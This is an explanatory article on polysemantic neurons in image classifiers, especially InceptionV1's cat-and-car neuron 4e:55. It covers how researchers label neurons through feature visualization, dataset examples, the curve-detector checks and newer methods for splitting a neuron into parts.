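# Polysemantic neurons in image networks: the InceptionV1 cases and what single-neuron labels miss

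## InceptionV1 and what it means to label a neuron

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several things with no obvious connection between them. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed studying neural networks one neuron and one connection at a time. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence that networks mix unrelated things. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field, Cammarata included, misread the famous cases.

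### The network

A team from Google and two American universities built InceptionV1 for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition in recognizing what photographs show. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) called their entry GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*; the name InceptionV1 came into use once the design had successors. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Around a hundred of these are kinds of dog, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, so a good part of the network deals with dogs.

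Most of InceptionV1's 22 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a set of weights learned in training and adds up the results. Applying one set of weights at every position produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The first layer slides windows of 7 by 7 pixels over the photograph and produces 64 channels, each a grid of 112 by 112 numbers. Later layers slide their windows over the previous layer's channels, so each window covers a small patch of many channels at once.

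A channel uses the same weights at every position, so one that detects curves detects them anywhere in the image. Researchers therefore treat a whole channel as one neuron. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs at one position for one image.

Before that number leaves the neuron it passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a rule that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the window, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant that training also sets, then

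activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Szegedy and colleagues put a ReLU after every convolution. The ReLU leaves a positive sum such as 2.4 unchanged and replaces any negative sum with 0. Sums of −0.1 and −3.1 both become 0, so the next layer receives the same value whether an image puts the sum slightly below zero or far below it.

InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutions followed by nine blocks called Inception modules. Each module runs four branches on the same input: one with 1×1 windows, one with 3×3, one with 5×5, and one that first takes the largest value in each neighbourhood. It then stacks the channels from all four into one list. Across the modules, the grid gets coarser and the list gets longer, from 256 channels on a 28 by 28 grid in the first module to 1,024 channels on a 7 by 7 grid in the last. The network then averages each of the 1,024 channels over its grid and computes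 the scores for the 1,000 categories from these averages.

Researchers who study the network's insides call the modules mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, and treat each as a layer. "4e:55" means channel 55 of layer mixed4e. That layer has 832 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so a single photograph produces 196 activations for neuron 4e:55 and 163,072 for the whole layer. The nine modules together output 5,488 channels. The usual figure for the whole network is about 10,000 neurons, which Olah also gave in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. That figure must include channels other than the modules' outputs, such as those of the narrow layers inside the modules.

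A channel number identifies a particular detector only within one trained copy of the network, because training starts from random weights and nothing in it fixes which channel learns which detector. Several copies are in circulation, and one stated purpose of OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online catalogue with a picture for every neuron of several vision networks, was to end confusion over which of "the five versions of InceptionV1" a researcher meant.

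Many programmers will first meet InceptionV1 through PyTorch's copy. *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* describes its weights as ported from the original paper. But the code adds batch normalization, a rescaling step that the 2014 design lacks, and it uses 3×3 windows where the paper has 5×5, which a comment in the code calls a known bug. A network with windows of a different size cannot hold the same weights. The tutorial for Lucent, a program for visualizing neurons, loads this copy under the name InceptionV1, but channel 55 of its layer "inception4e" is unlikely to be the cat and car neuron.

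### Neurons and directions

At each position in the image, a layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A layer with three neurons gives points in three-dimensional space, and mixed4e gives points in 832-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is any weighted combination of the layer's neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others.

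Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and three kinds of image produce the invented activations below. The last column gives the value along the direction with weights ½, ½ and −½.

| Image | A | B | C | ½A + ½B − ½C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Car front | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog head | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who inspects the neurons one at a time finds three confusing detectors: A responds to cats and cars, B to cats and dogs, and C to cars and dogs. The direction in the last column responds to cats alone, and the weights ½, −½, ½ would give a direction that responds to cars alone. The next layer can use such a direction as easily as a neuron, since it only forms weighted sums of its input. The neurons differ from other directions because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

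In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a car front. Olah and colleagues equate features with directions, and add that the direction is often just one neuron. The invented layer has enough neurons to give each of its three features its own, yet every neuron responds to two unrelated things. Polysemanticity alone therefore does not prove superposition, which is the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the features lie at right angles to each other, so they don't interfere, but they don't line up with the axes of the neurons.

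### Labels, and when two inputs count as unrelated

A label is a word or short phrase describing what a neuron responds to, such as "curve", "wheel" or "dog head". It is a hypothesis, and other hypotheses can fit the same photographs. Olah's talk uses neuron 4b:409 as an example. Pictures of dog heads excite it, but they would also excite a neuron that detected snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Olah settled on "dog head" because an image optimized by computer to excite the neuron contained a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as on a head.

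The glossary in *Zoom In* classifies neurons by what they respond to. A pure neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. A multifaceted neuron responds to several different cases, whether or not they are related. Every polysemantic neuron is therefore multifaceted, but a multifaceted neuron whose cases are related is not polysemantic.

The standard example of invariance is a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Left-facing and right-facing heads have little in common as arrangements of pixels, because the snout, eyes and neck change sides. Olah and colleagues found that the network processes the two orientations in separate, mirrored pathways over three layers. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights. Both then excite a further neuron, which responds to heads facing either way.

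Suppose all the weights are 1 or −1 and everything else is left out. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute max(0, l − r) and max(0, r − l), and the last neuron adds the results. If l = 5 and r = 1, the pathways give 4 and 0, and the sum is 4. Swapping the values of l and r gives the same sum. If l = r = 3, both pathways give 0 and the last neuron outputs 0. This is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

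The researchers had not expected the network to be sensitive to how the parts of the animal are arranged. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, not to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The positions that excite the final neuron also shift with the direction the head faces, so that the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. The two pathways are not the whole mechanism, because there are also more direct routes to the head detectors, but they do affect the output. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

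Inputs that look different can still be related. A polysemantic neuron is defined as one that responds to unrelated inputs, but *Zoom In* gives no way to measure whether inputs are unrelated. The circuit doesn't settle the question either, because a neuron can combine evidence for cats and cars with the same arithmetic that combines left-facing and right-facing dogs. The two views of a dog are related because one object produces both. A person has to judge whether cats and cars are related in any such way, and that judgement can change. *Media Monitor* (2026), in a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron has one feature, and calling it polysemantic was a mistake about what that feature is.

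### Why researchers wanted labels

The purpose of the labels was to make the weights readable. *Visualizing Weights* describes the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid of numbers, 5 by 5 for instance, that shows how strongly the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one from each relative position. (In most branches of InceptionV1 a 1×1 convolution comes first, so Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together to get such a grid, which ignores the ReLU between them.) Interpreting the grid requires knowing what the two neurons detect.

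Once both neurons have labels, the grid of weights between them can be read as a claim about what they detect. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of its catalogue, neuron 4c:447 is a car detector that the network builds from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. *Zoom In* describes a car neuron in the same layer whose weights favour windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Those weights can be read as the claim that cars have windows above their wheels, which is true. Olah compares someone without labels to a programmer whose code has lost its definitions, so that a line reads "is_car = ???". In the talk, understanding the neurons is the first step of reverse engineering a network, and understanding the weights is the second.

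*Curve detectors* argues that if every neuron were meaningful, and the connections between neurons were too, it would open a path to completely reverse engineering neural networks. By the time of the 2020 talk, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons as quite well understood, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers, where neurons detect such things as edges and curves. *Zoom In* notes a literature sceptical of such labels, which argues that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot see, and that neurons that seem interpretable may be misunderstood.

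Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret the weights between neurons, even for people who accept the neurons' labels. If two neurons have one meaning each, the weight between them describes one connection. If each has five unrelated meanings, the same weight stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't distinguish them. It therefore matters why such neurons exist, and there are three explanations.

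*Zoom In* popularized the account that a network has more features to store than it has neurons, so it spreads features over neurons that mainly do something else, and unrelated features end up sharing a neuron. Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the neurons, and that what they took for arbitrary mixtures mostly comes from a neuron's response to a single pattern extending to related patterns during training. A third account locates the meaning in directions, so a single neuron, like A, B and C in the table above, may look incoherent because it is the wrong thing to label.

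## How researchers find out what a neuron responds to

All three explanations start from the observation that some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. To see this, researchers sort real photographs by how strongly each one excites a neuron (dataset examples), and they have a computer construct an image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible (feature visualization).

### Constructing an image by optimization

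Feature visualization adjusts the input image while keeping the network's trained weights fixed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the version of this method that produced the well-known pictures of InceptionV1's neurons.

The computer starts with random noise and passes it through the network. For every colour value of every pixel, it then calculates how much the neuron's activation would change if that value rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The computer moves each value a small distance in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process with the new image. If x is the image, a(x) the activation and η the size of the step, then

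new x = x + η · ∇a(x)

Suppose raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.03, while raising its blue value by 0.01 would lower it by 0.01. The rates are 3 and −1, so the step makes the pixel redder and a little less blue. The value being maximized, a(x), can be the activation at one position or the activations over the neuron's whole grid. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximize activations over the whole grid, which favours images that repeat the pattern in many places.

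Without further restrictions, optimizing an image to excite a neuron produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite it strongly. Photographs make up a tiny share of all possible images, and many of the others also satisfy the objective without being recognizable, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) explain in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspected layers that move their window more than one pixel at a time. InceptionV1's first layer moves its 7 by 7 window two pixels at a time, so a pixel falls inside 9, 12 or 16 windows depending on its row and column. Because each window contributes to the gradient, the gradient tends to vary in a fine checkerboard, which each optimization step partly adds to the image.

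One remedy is to penalize fine detail. The computer maximizes

a(x) − λ · (total difference between neighbouring pixels)

where λ sets how much smoothness counts. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also discourage real edges, which are as sharp as the noise.

Small random shifts and rotations disrupt fine patterns that excite the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, but an eye remains recognizable. Before each step in making the pictures for *Feature Visualization*, the computer shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

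The authors also had the computer adjust waves instead of pixels. An image can be described as a sum of waves, with coarse waves for large areas of light and dark and fine ones for detail. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas the strengths of these waves are much less correlated. The waves are scaled so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy. The method also removes the correlations between colours, which the authors measured in the training photographs. The objective and its maxima stay the same, but a step of a given size now changes the coarse waves more than the fine ones. The authors couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also affects which maximum it reaches. They ran 2,560 steps for each image.

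A stronger restriction is to add a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

### What a single image can hide

Even a clean picture shows only one very strong stimulus. If a cat face produces an activation of 10 in some neuron and a car front produces 9, optimization may settle on the cat face and never show the car front. Starting again from different noise may not help. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by Erhan and others that many random starts usually led to the same picture. The picture may also combine both stimuli in a way that is hard to read, as Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

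The solution in *Feature Visualization* is to optimize several images at once and add a diversity term, which rises as the images become less alike. To measure likeness, the computer takes the channels of one layer and, for each pair of channels i and j, multiplies their activations at every position and adds up the products:

G_ij = Σ_x,y layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

G_ij is large when the two channels are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving an object across the image barely changes it. The values of G for one image form a long list of numbers, and the computer compares the lists for two images by their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no active entries in common. The diversity term is the negative sum over all pairs of images a and b:

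C = − Σ_a Σ_b≠a (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

A simple example has a batch of two images and a layer with only two channels, one for fur and one for metal. If both images activate only the fur channel, their similarity is 1, and since the formula counts each pair twice, C = −2. If one image activates only fur and the other only metal, C = 0. The computer maximizes C together with the activations, so the mixed batch scores higher as long as the metal image activates the neuron nearly as strongly as a second fur image would.

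Researchers changed their label for neuron 4a:143 after using the diversity term. The single optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. In the batch optimized with the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For neuron 4e:55, the batch contained cats, foxes and cars.

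However, a strange image in such a batch doesn't prove that the neuron has a second response. The authors warn that pushing the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and make the images differ in unnatural ways.

Nguyen and colleagues had used real photographs to find a neuron's different responses a year earlier, in a method they called multifaceted feature visualization. For a neuron inside the network, it works as follows:

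1. From 50,000 photographs, take the 1,000 that excite the neuron most.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's whole layer for each photograph, and use them to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into clusters, and average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each.
4. Run the optimization once from each average image, instead of from noise.

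The method was tested on a variant of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For the output neuron that stands for "grocery store", it produced separate pictures of rows of produce and of a shop front. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the facets became more varied in later layers.

The picture produced for one late-layer neuron seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that excited the neuron most also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested the label "something underwater". They also considered that it might be a true mixture, or that their clusters had failed to separate the animals from the divers. Two methods for tracing which pixels excited the neuron didn't settle which explanation was right. Researchers disagree similarly about the cat and car neuron, because a list of the things that excite a neuron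 doesn't show whether a single description covers them all.

The number of pictures doesn't show how many features a neuron responds to, because a person chooses how many clusters to make. Different starting points can also lead to the same picture. In one case, optimization turned a white photocopier and a truck into the same yellow dog.

### Photographs that excite the neuron strongly and weakly

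To collect dataset examples, researchers pass a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly each activates the neuron. The photographs need no regularization, but they can mislead by coincidence. An image optimized for neuron 3b:379 contains curves. Many of the photographs that most excite the neuron show clocks, which happen to have curved rims, so the photographs alone would suggest that it detects clocks.

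Olah and colleagues use optimized images and photographs together. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which establishes a causal link. Later experiments, however, cast doubt on how well people interpret such images. Photographs show what activates the neuron in practice and whether it responds to a second kind of stimulus.

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can't alone rule out a second stimulus. Neuron 3b:379 activates positively in only about 11 percent of cases, and most of those activations are weak, because their frequency falls exponentially with strength. A neuron could respond strongly to curves and moderately to something else, and the top photographs would show only curves. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection to selecting images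 by a cutoff. When strong activations are rare, the selected images tend to lie just above the cutoff, so moving it slightly can replace many of them and change what the neuron appears to detect.

To avoid relying on the top photographs, Cammarata divided the activations of neuron 3b:379, including the negative sums that the ReLU removes, into bands and drew the same number of images from each. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and unrelated images. The highest values came from clear curves at the right angle, and weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines tended to give values near zero, and curves facing the wrong way gave the most negative values.

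This is how a curve detector should behave, but Cammarata had not classed many of the weakly activating images as curves. How much these images matter depends on whether all images count equally or are weighted by activation. Suppose 1,000 images each produce an activation of 1, and 10 images each produce 200. The weak images are 99 percent of the cases, but they contribute 1,000 to the total activation, while the strong ones contribute 2,000. When the researchers weighted the images for 3b:379 by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total.

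To explain the remaining images, the researchers measured how much each neuron in the previous layer had excited the neuron. The sum inside the ReLU has one term wᵢxᵢ for each input, and that term is exactly the input's contribution. When the researchers turned these contributions into pictures, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the "unrelated" images. They attributed the others to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible, but it depends largely on one person's sorting, and that person had helped to propose the label.

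### Seven checks on the curve detectors

Neuron 3b:379 belongs to a family of ten neurons in layer mixed3b that each respond to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and proposed using the same arguments to test what other neurons detect.

| Check | Result for the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimization reliably produces curves. |
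| Dataset examples | The strongest photographs contain curves at the expected angle. Moderate ones contain flawed or slightly turned curves. |
| Synthetic images | Drawn curves excite a neuron only near its angle. Straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly. |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and the next one's rises. Together they cover the full circle. |
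| Construction from earlier layers | The weights form a recognizable method for detecting curves, with positive weights arranged along the curve. |
| Use by later layers | Detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from these neurons in the expected way. |
| Rebuilding by hand | Weights that researchers set by hand closely imitate the original neurons. |

For the last check, the researchers wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these neurons with InceptionV1's on drawn curves, and the artificial neurons approximate the originals across a range of sizes and angles. This shows that the researchers' description is enough to produce the main behaviour, though the original neurons may also do other things.

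Calling these neurons pure means claiming that they respond only to curves. Examples of curves can't establish that, so researchers looked for a second stimulus. Optimization produced only curves, even with the diversity term, which makes a second, equally strong stimulus unlikely. Sampling across all levels of activation would have turned up a common weaker one. Researchers also found no sign of another cause in the weights, though many small weights remained unexplained. Olah and colleagues concluded that any other stimulus must be rare or must excite the neurons more weakly.

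Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which that label didn't explain. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the single label "tilted circle" covers all three angles.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took them months. They could draw as many test curves as they liked, at any angle and size, which is harder to do with cat faces. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some checks take much more effort for neurons in later layers, though they suggest using 3D models to make synthetic dog heads. They expect the weight-based checks to remain easy, but those checks depend on knowing what the connected neurons detect, and in later layers some of those neurons may be polysemantic too.

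### Newer methods, and splitting a neuron into parts

Optimization often gives poor results on larger, more recent networks, where the pictures tend to fill with repeated fragments. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the objective from finding the image with the highest activation to finding one that produces the same distribution of activations, in several layers, as real image patches that excite the neuron.

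The computer compares two spreads of activations by sorting both lists and matching the values by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations 9, 1 and 5 in the generated image, and the sorted averages for the real patches are 2, 4 and 6. The 9 should then become 6, the 1 should become 2, and the 5 should become 4. The error is the average of the squared differences, (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. An image with too many copies of an eye would have too many high activations in some channels, which would raise the error, so reducing the error discourages repetition.

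Because the target comes from photographs, it could reintroduce coincidental details, such as the grass behind an animal. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's response. They asked 42 people to use the pictures to predict how covering part of an image would affect a neuron. For nine neurons inside ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL and 87 percent with the older kind of optimization. VITAL's pictures are clearer, but they are weaker evidence of what causes the neuron to respond, since a detail can appear because it is common in the reference photographs, and only the estimated weights guard against that.

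Other recent methods rely on image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a text prompt until the image that Stable Diffusion generates from it excites a chosen neuron. Zhou and colleagues object that a text prompt limits what such a method can express, and steer the generator by the activation itself. Their method aims to draw images with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

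where p(x) is how likely the image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. With β = 0.5, an activation 2 higher makes an image about 2.7 times as likely. There is no cutoff, so moderately exciting images appear as well as extreme ones. Zhou and colleagues used it for features that a second network had learned from DINOv3, a recent vision network, and not for single neurons.

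Improving the picture made for a polysemantic neuron may only give a clearer mixture of the things that excite it, so some researchers separate those things first. Görgün and colleagues sorted the image patches that excite a neuron into clusters and made one picture for each cluster. The pictures for channel 485 of ResNet-50 showed a burrito and the body of a dog, and those for channel 909 showed a mattress and a racing car.

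Hesse and colleagues split a neuron into separate channels. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and different neurons in the previous layer excite it in each case. The researchers made two copies of the channel, removing from one the inputs that mattered mainly for cauliflowers and from the other those that mattered mainly for clocks. A third channel corrects for whatever the copies count twice, so the network's output stays the same. The optimized image for the original channel mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns. Each copy's image showed mostly one of them, though cauliflower was still faintly visible in the clock image. The method needs category labels and handles two categories at a time.

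Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *DUNE*. Their program takes the image regions that excite a neuron most and calculates the contributions wᵢxᵢ from the previous layer for each. It then groups regions with similar contributions, using the data to set the number of groups. It gives each group its own subunit and divides the neuron's weights among the subunits. If a weight of 6 from a fur detector matters only for the dog group, the dog subunit receives all of it. If a weight of 3 matters equally for dogs, violins and oceans, each of the three subunits receives 1. The subunits always add up to the original sum, so splitting the neuron doesn't change what the network computes.

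On DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, researchers scored the similarity of the images that most strongly activated each unit. The score rose from 36 for the original neurons to 65 for the subunits, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. Bağcı and colleagues caution that such scores may not fully capture whether a unit represents a single concept.

Both ways of splitting a neuron rely on different concepts reaching it through different neurons in the previous layer. Different views of one object can also reach it through different neurons. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so a program that groups contributions could split it into two subunits, although a person would say that it detects one thing. A successful split is therefore good evidence that a neuron has several sources of excitation, but it doesn't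 show whether those sources are unrelated.

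## The documented neurons in InceptionV1 and other image networks

Researchers have checked some of the reported polysemantic neurons far more thoroughly than others. The published evidence for neuron 4e:55 includes both optimized images and photographs, while for at least one later example the evidence is a small grid of the photographs that activate the neuron most.

### Neuron 4e:55

Neuron 4e:55 first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017. Most of the neurons in that article respond to things that look different but have an obvious connection, such as the many kinds of ball that excite neuron 5a:9. *Feature Visualization* listed 4e:55 among neurons that "represent strange mixtures of ideas", and described its stimuli as two types of animal face and car bodies. The article showed photographs that excite the neuron, a single optimized image, and the batch of cats, foxes and cars that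 the diversity term produced.

Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The list no longer included foxes, and the legs were new. *Zoom In* refers readers to the 2017 article for more depth, but the text of that article doesn't mention legs.

Olah and colleagues state that the neuron responds to cats and cars separately, not to a feature they share. They cite the optimized images, which show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. If the neuron responded only to an outline that cats and cars have in common, whiskers and fur would not raise its activation, and the optimization would be unlikely to produce them.

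This is a good argument against a neuron that responds only to an outline, but a weaker one against a neuron that responds mainly to a shared shape and a little to the details around it. Suppose the shape adds 6 to the activation, whiskers add 2 and shiny metal adds 2. A cat face and a car front would then both produce 8. The optimized images would show whiskers in one case and metal in the other, even though three quarters of the activation came from the shared shape. The diversity term makes this harder to notice because it rewards differences between the images. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports that Cammarata now proposes a V shape. That would be a shared feature of this kind.

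Edited or drawn images, such as a cat face without whiskers or the bare shape, could help to separate these possibilities. Neither article reports such a test for 4e:55 or traces the weights that lead into it. Olah and colleagues ran seven checks on the curve detectors, and the published case for 4e:55 uses two of them, feature visualization and dataset examples. The articles also don't give the activations that cats and cars produce, which are needed to check whether the neuron is polysemantic in the usual sense. *Curve detectors* describes such neurons as "roughly equally preferring different kinds of stimuli", and a neuron that responded strongly to cats and faintly to cars would not fit that description.

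### Other neurons in InceptionV1

The table lists other InceptionV1 neurons that respond to several different-looking stimuli, including some whose stimuli all fit a single description. The layer conv2d1 is the second of the three ordinary convolutions before the Inception modules.

| Neuron | What excites it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4a:97 | Four kinds of curvy pattern | Optimized images with and without the diversity term; photographs |
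| 4a:143 | The texture of fur | The same |
| 5a:9 | Balls of many kinds | The same |
| conv2d1:44 | Brightness gradients, colour contrast, edge patterns | Optimized images; photographs at several strengths; a split into directions |
| 3b:376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | The same |
| 3b:359 (or 349) | Curves at two very different angles | An earlier survey; a split into directions, repeated with other settings |
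| 5a:233, PyTorch copy | Dog noses, metal poles, perhaps boats | Photographs only |

The three neurons from *Feature Visualization* at the top of the table are multifaceted, but their stimuli are related. A spoon also excites the fur neuron, which shows that a texture can connect otherwise unrelated objects. Listed by object, the neuron's stimuli would be "dogs and spoons", which might look like an arbitrary mixture.

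The evidence for the next three neurons comes largely from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024). Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If one neuron contributes to several directions with different meanings, that suggests it helps represent several features. Gorton looked at photographs from ten bands of activation, from zero to the maximum, so the results don't depend only on the strongest examples.

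Olah's team had been unable to categorize neuron conv2d1:44. Gorton's autoencoder split it into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, for colour contrast, and for complex Gabor patterns. The complex Gabor detectors respond to edges largely regardless of their exact position or which side is dark. All of these visual properties are simple, but no single everyday word covers them, and Gorton describes the neuron as quite polysemantic.

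Neuron 3b:376 is a less convincing example of polysemanticity. The autoencoder replaced it with a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries at the same angle. These two detectors are related, so the label "boundary, preferably furry" describes the whole neuron well.

The double-curve neuron, which Gorton calls 359 in the text and 349 in a caption, responds to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it into one direction for each angle and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes them to use fewer directions at once. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions rose. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two features, although a coarser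 label, such as "curves", would cover both. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early report and doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically.

Neuron 5a:233 is much stranger, and the evidence for it is weaker. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show it in one figure of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* as an example of a polysemantic neuron. They write that it "seems to respond" to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. They don't include an optimized image, examples that activate the neuron less strongly, or an analysis of its inputs. The photographs don't show whether the neuron is responding to some property that noses and poles share, such as a highlight on a shiny surface.

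Black and colleagues also used PyTorch's copy of InceptionV1, so their neuron is not channel 233 of mixed5a in the network that Olah's team studied. Gorton took more care to match the original network. Lucent's port of it had introduced small errors in one normalization step that significantly changed the network's behaviour, and Gorton corrected them before training the autoencoders.

### How common such neurons are in InceptionV1

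In 2020 Olah's team sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families. These are all the neurons in the three ordinary convolutions and the first two Inception modules (64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480). The team judged each neuron from optimized images, photographs, and its connections to the layers before and after. The families included detectors of edges, colour contrasts, lines, curves, and boundaries between objects. Line detectors made up about a quarter of the neurons in the third layer.

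The team sorted the neurons by family and did not count how many were polysemantic. They suspected that some families were real and regarded others as convenient groupings. They studied some neurons in great detail and others for only a few minutes. A few minutes is enough to recognize a curve detector but not to rule out that the neuron also responds to something else.

The last of these five layers, mixed3b, was particularly hard to describe. Many of its neurons can't be described simply in terms of edges or colours, but they aren't yet specific to an object either. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part and still respond to many other things. Whether these count as polysemantic depends partly on the definition, because a crude leg detector will also respond to other things shaped like legs.

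The survey also includes a neuron whose automatic label was misleading. When researchers matched neurons to labelled images by correlation, neuron 3b:372 matched cats best. Olah's team concluded that it detects whiskers pointing to the left. The correlation is real because cats have whiskers, but the label describes the animal instead of the pattern the neuron detects.

Olah estimated that the researchers understood about 3,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of the early ones, which suggests that they understood a much smaller share of the later ones. If "early" means these 1,056 neurons, they account for about 850 of the 3,000. The other 2,150 would be roughly a quarter of the 8,900 or so later neurons. The neurons the researchers did not understand well are not necessarily polysemantic. Some may be hard to describe for other reasons, and others may not have been studied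 closely.

Cammarata recalls that the researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer, which seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. *Zoom In* sounds more optimistic. Olah and colleagues wrote there that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, though they also wrote that networks often contain polysemantic neurons and described a car detector whose signal spreads into neurons that mainly detect dogs. The two accounts are compatible if the difficult neurons are concentrated near the output. Neither gives a count of polysemantic neurons, so we have only the researchers' impressions of how common they were in the original network.

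### Mixed neurons in AlexNet

Nguyen and colleagues had described mixed neurons in 2016, a year before 4e:55 appeared. Black and colleagues name their supplement and *Feature Visualization* as perhaps the first works to identify such neurons explicitly in image classifiers. (Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for the same phenomenon in brains.)

Nguyen and colleagues found their examples in fully connected layers of the AlexNet variant. Each neuron in such a layer takes input from every activation in the previous layer, so it has one activation for the whole image rather than one for each position. The network has two such hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 neurons each.

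The turtle and scuba diver neuron is number 22 in fc6. The label "something underwater" fits the animals and divers among the 15 photographs that excite it most, but a wider selection also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the optimization from an average of face or car photographs still produced something like a turtle with goggles.

Nguyen and colleagues then made heat maps of the pixels that contributed to the neuron's activation. The maps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, and also of a bell, human heads and car wheels. They noticed that most of these images contain a roughly circular outline that vaguely resembles goggles. They were unsure whether the neuron responds to that outline, responds to the objects themselves, or is one part of a pattern spread over many neurons. *Zoom In* is more confident about 4e:55, although neither article on that neuron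 reports heat maps.

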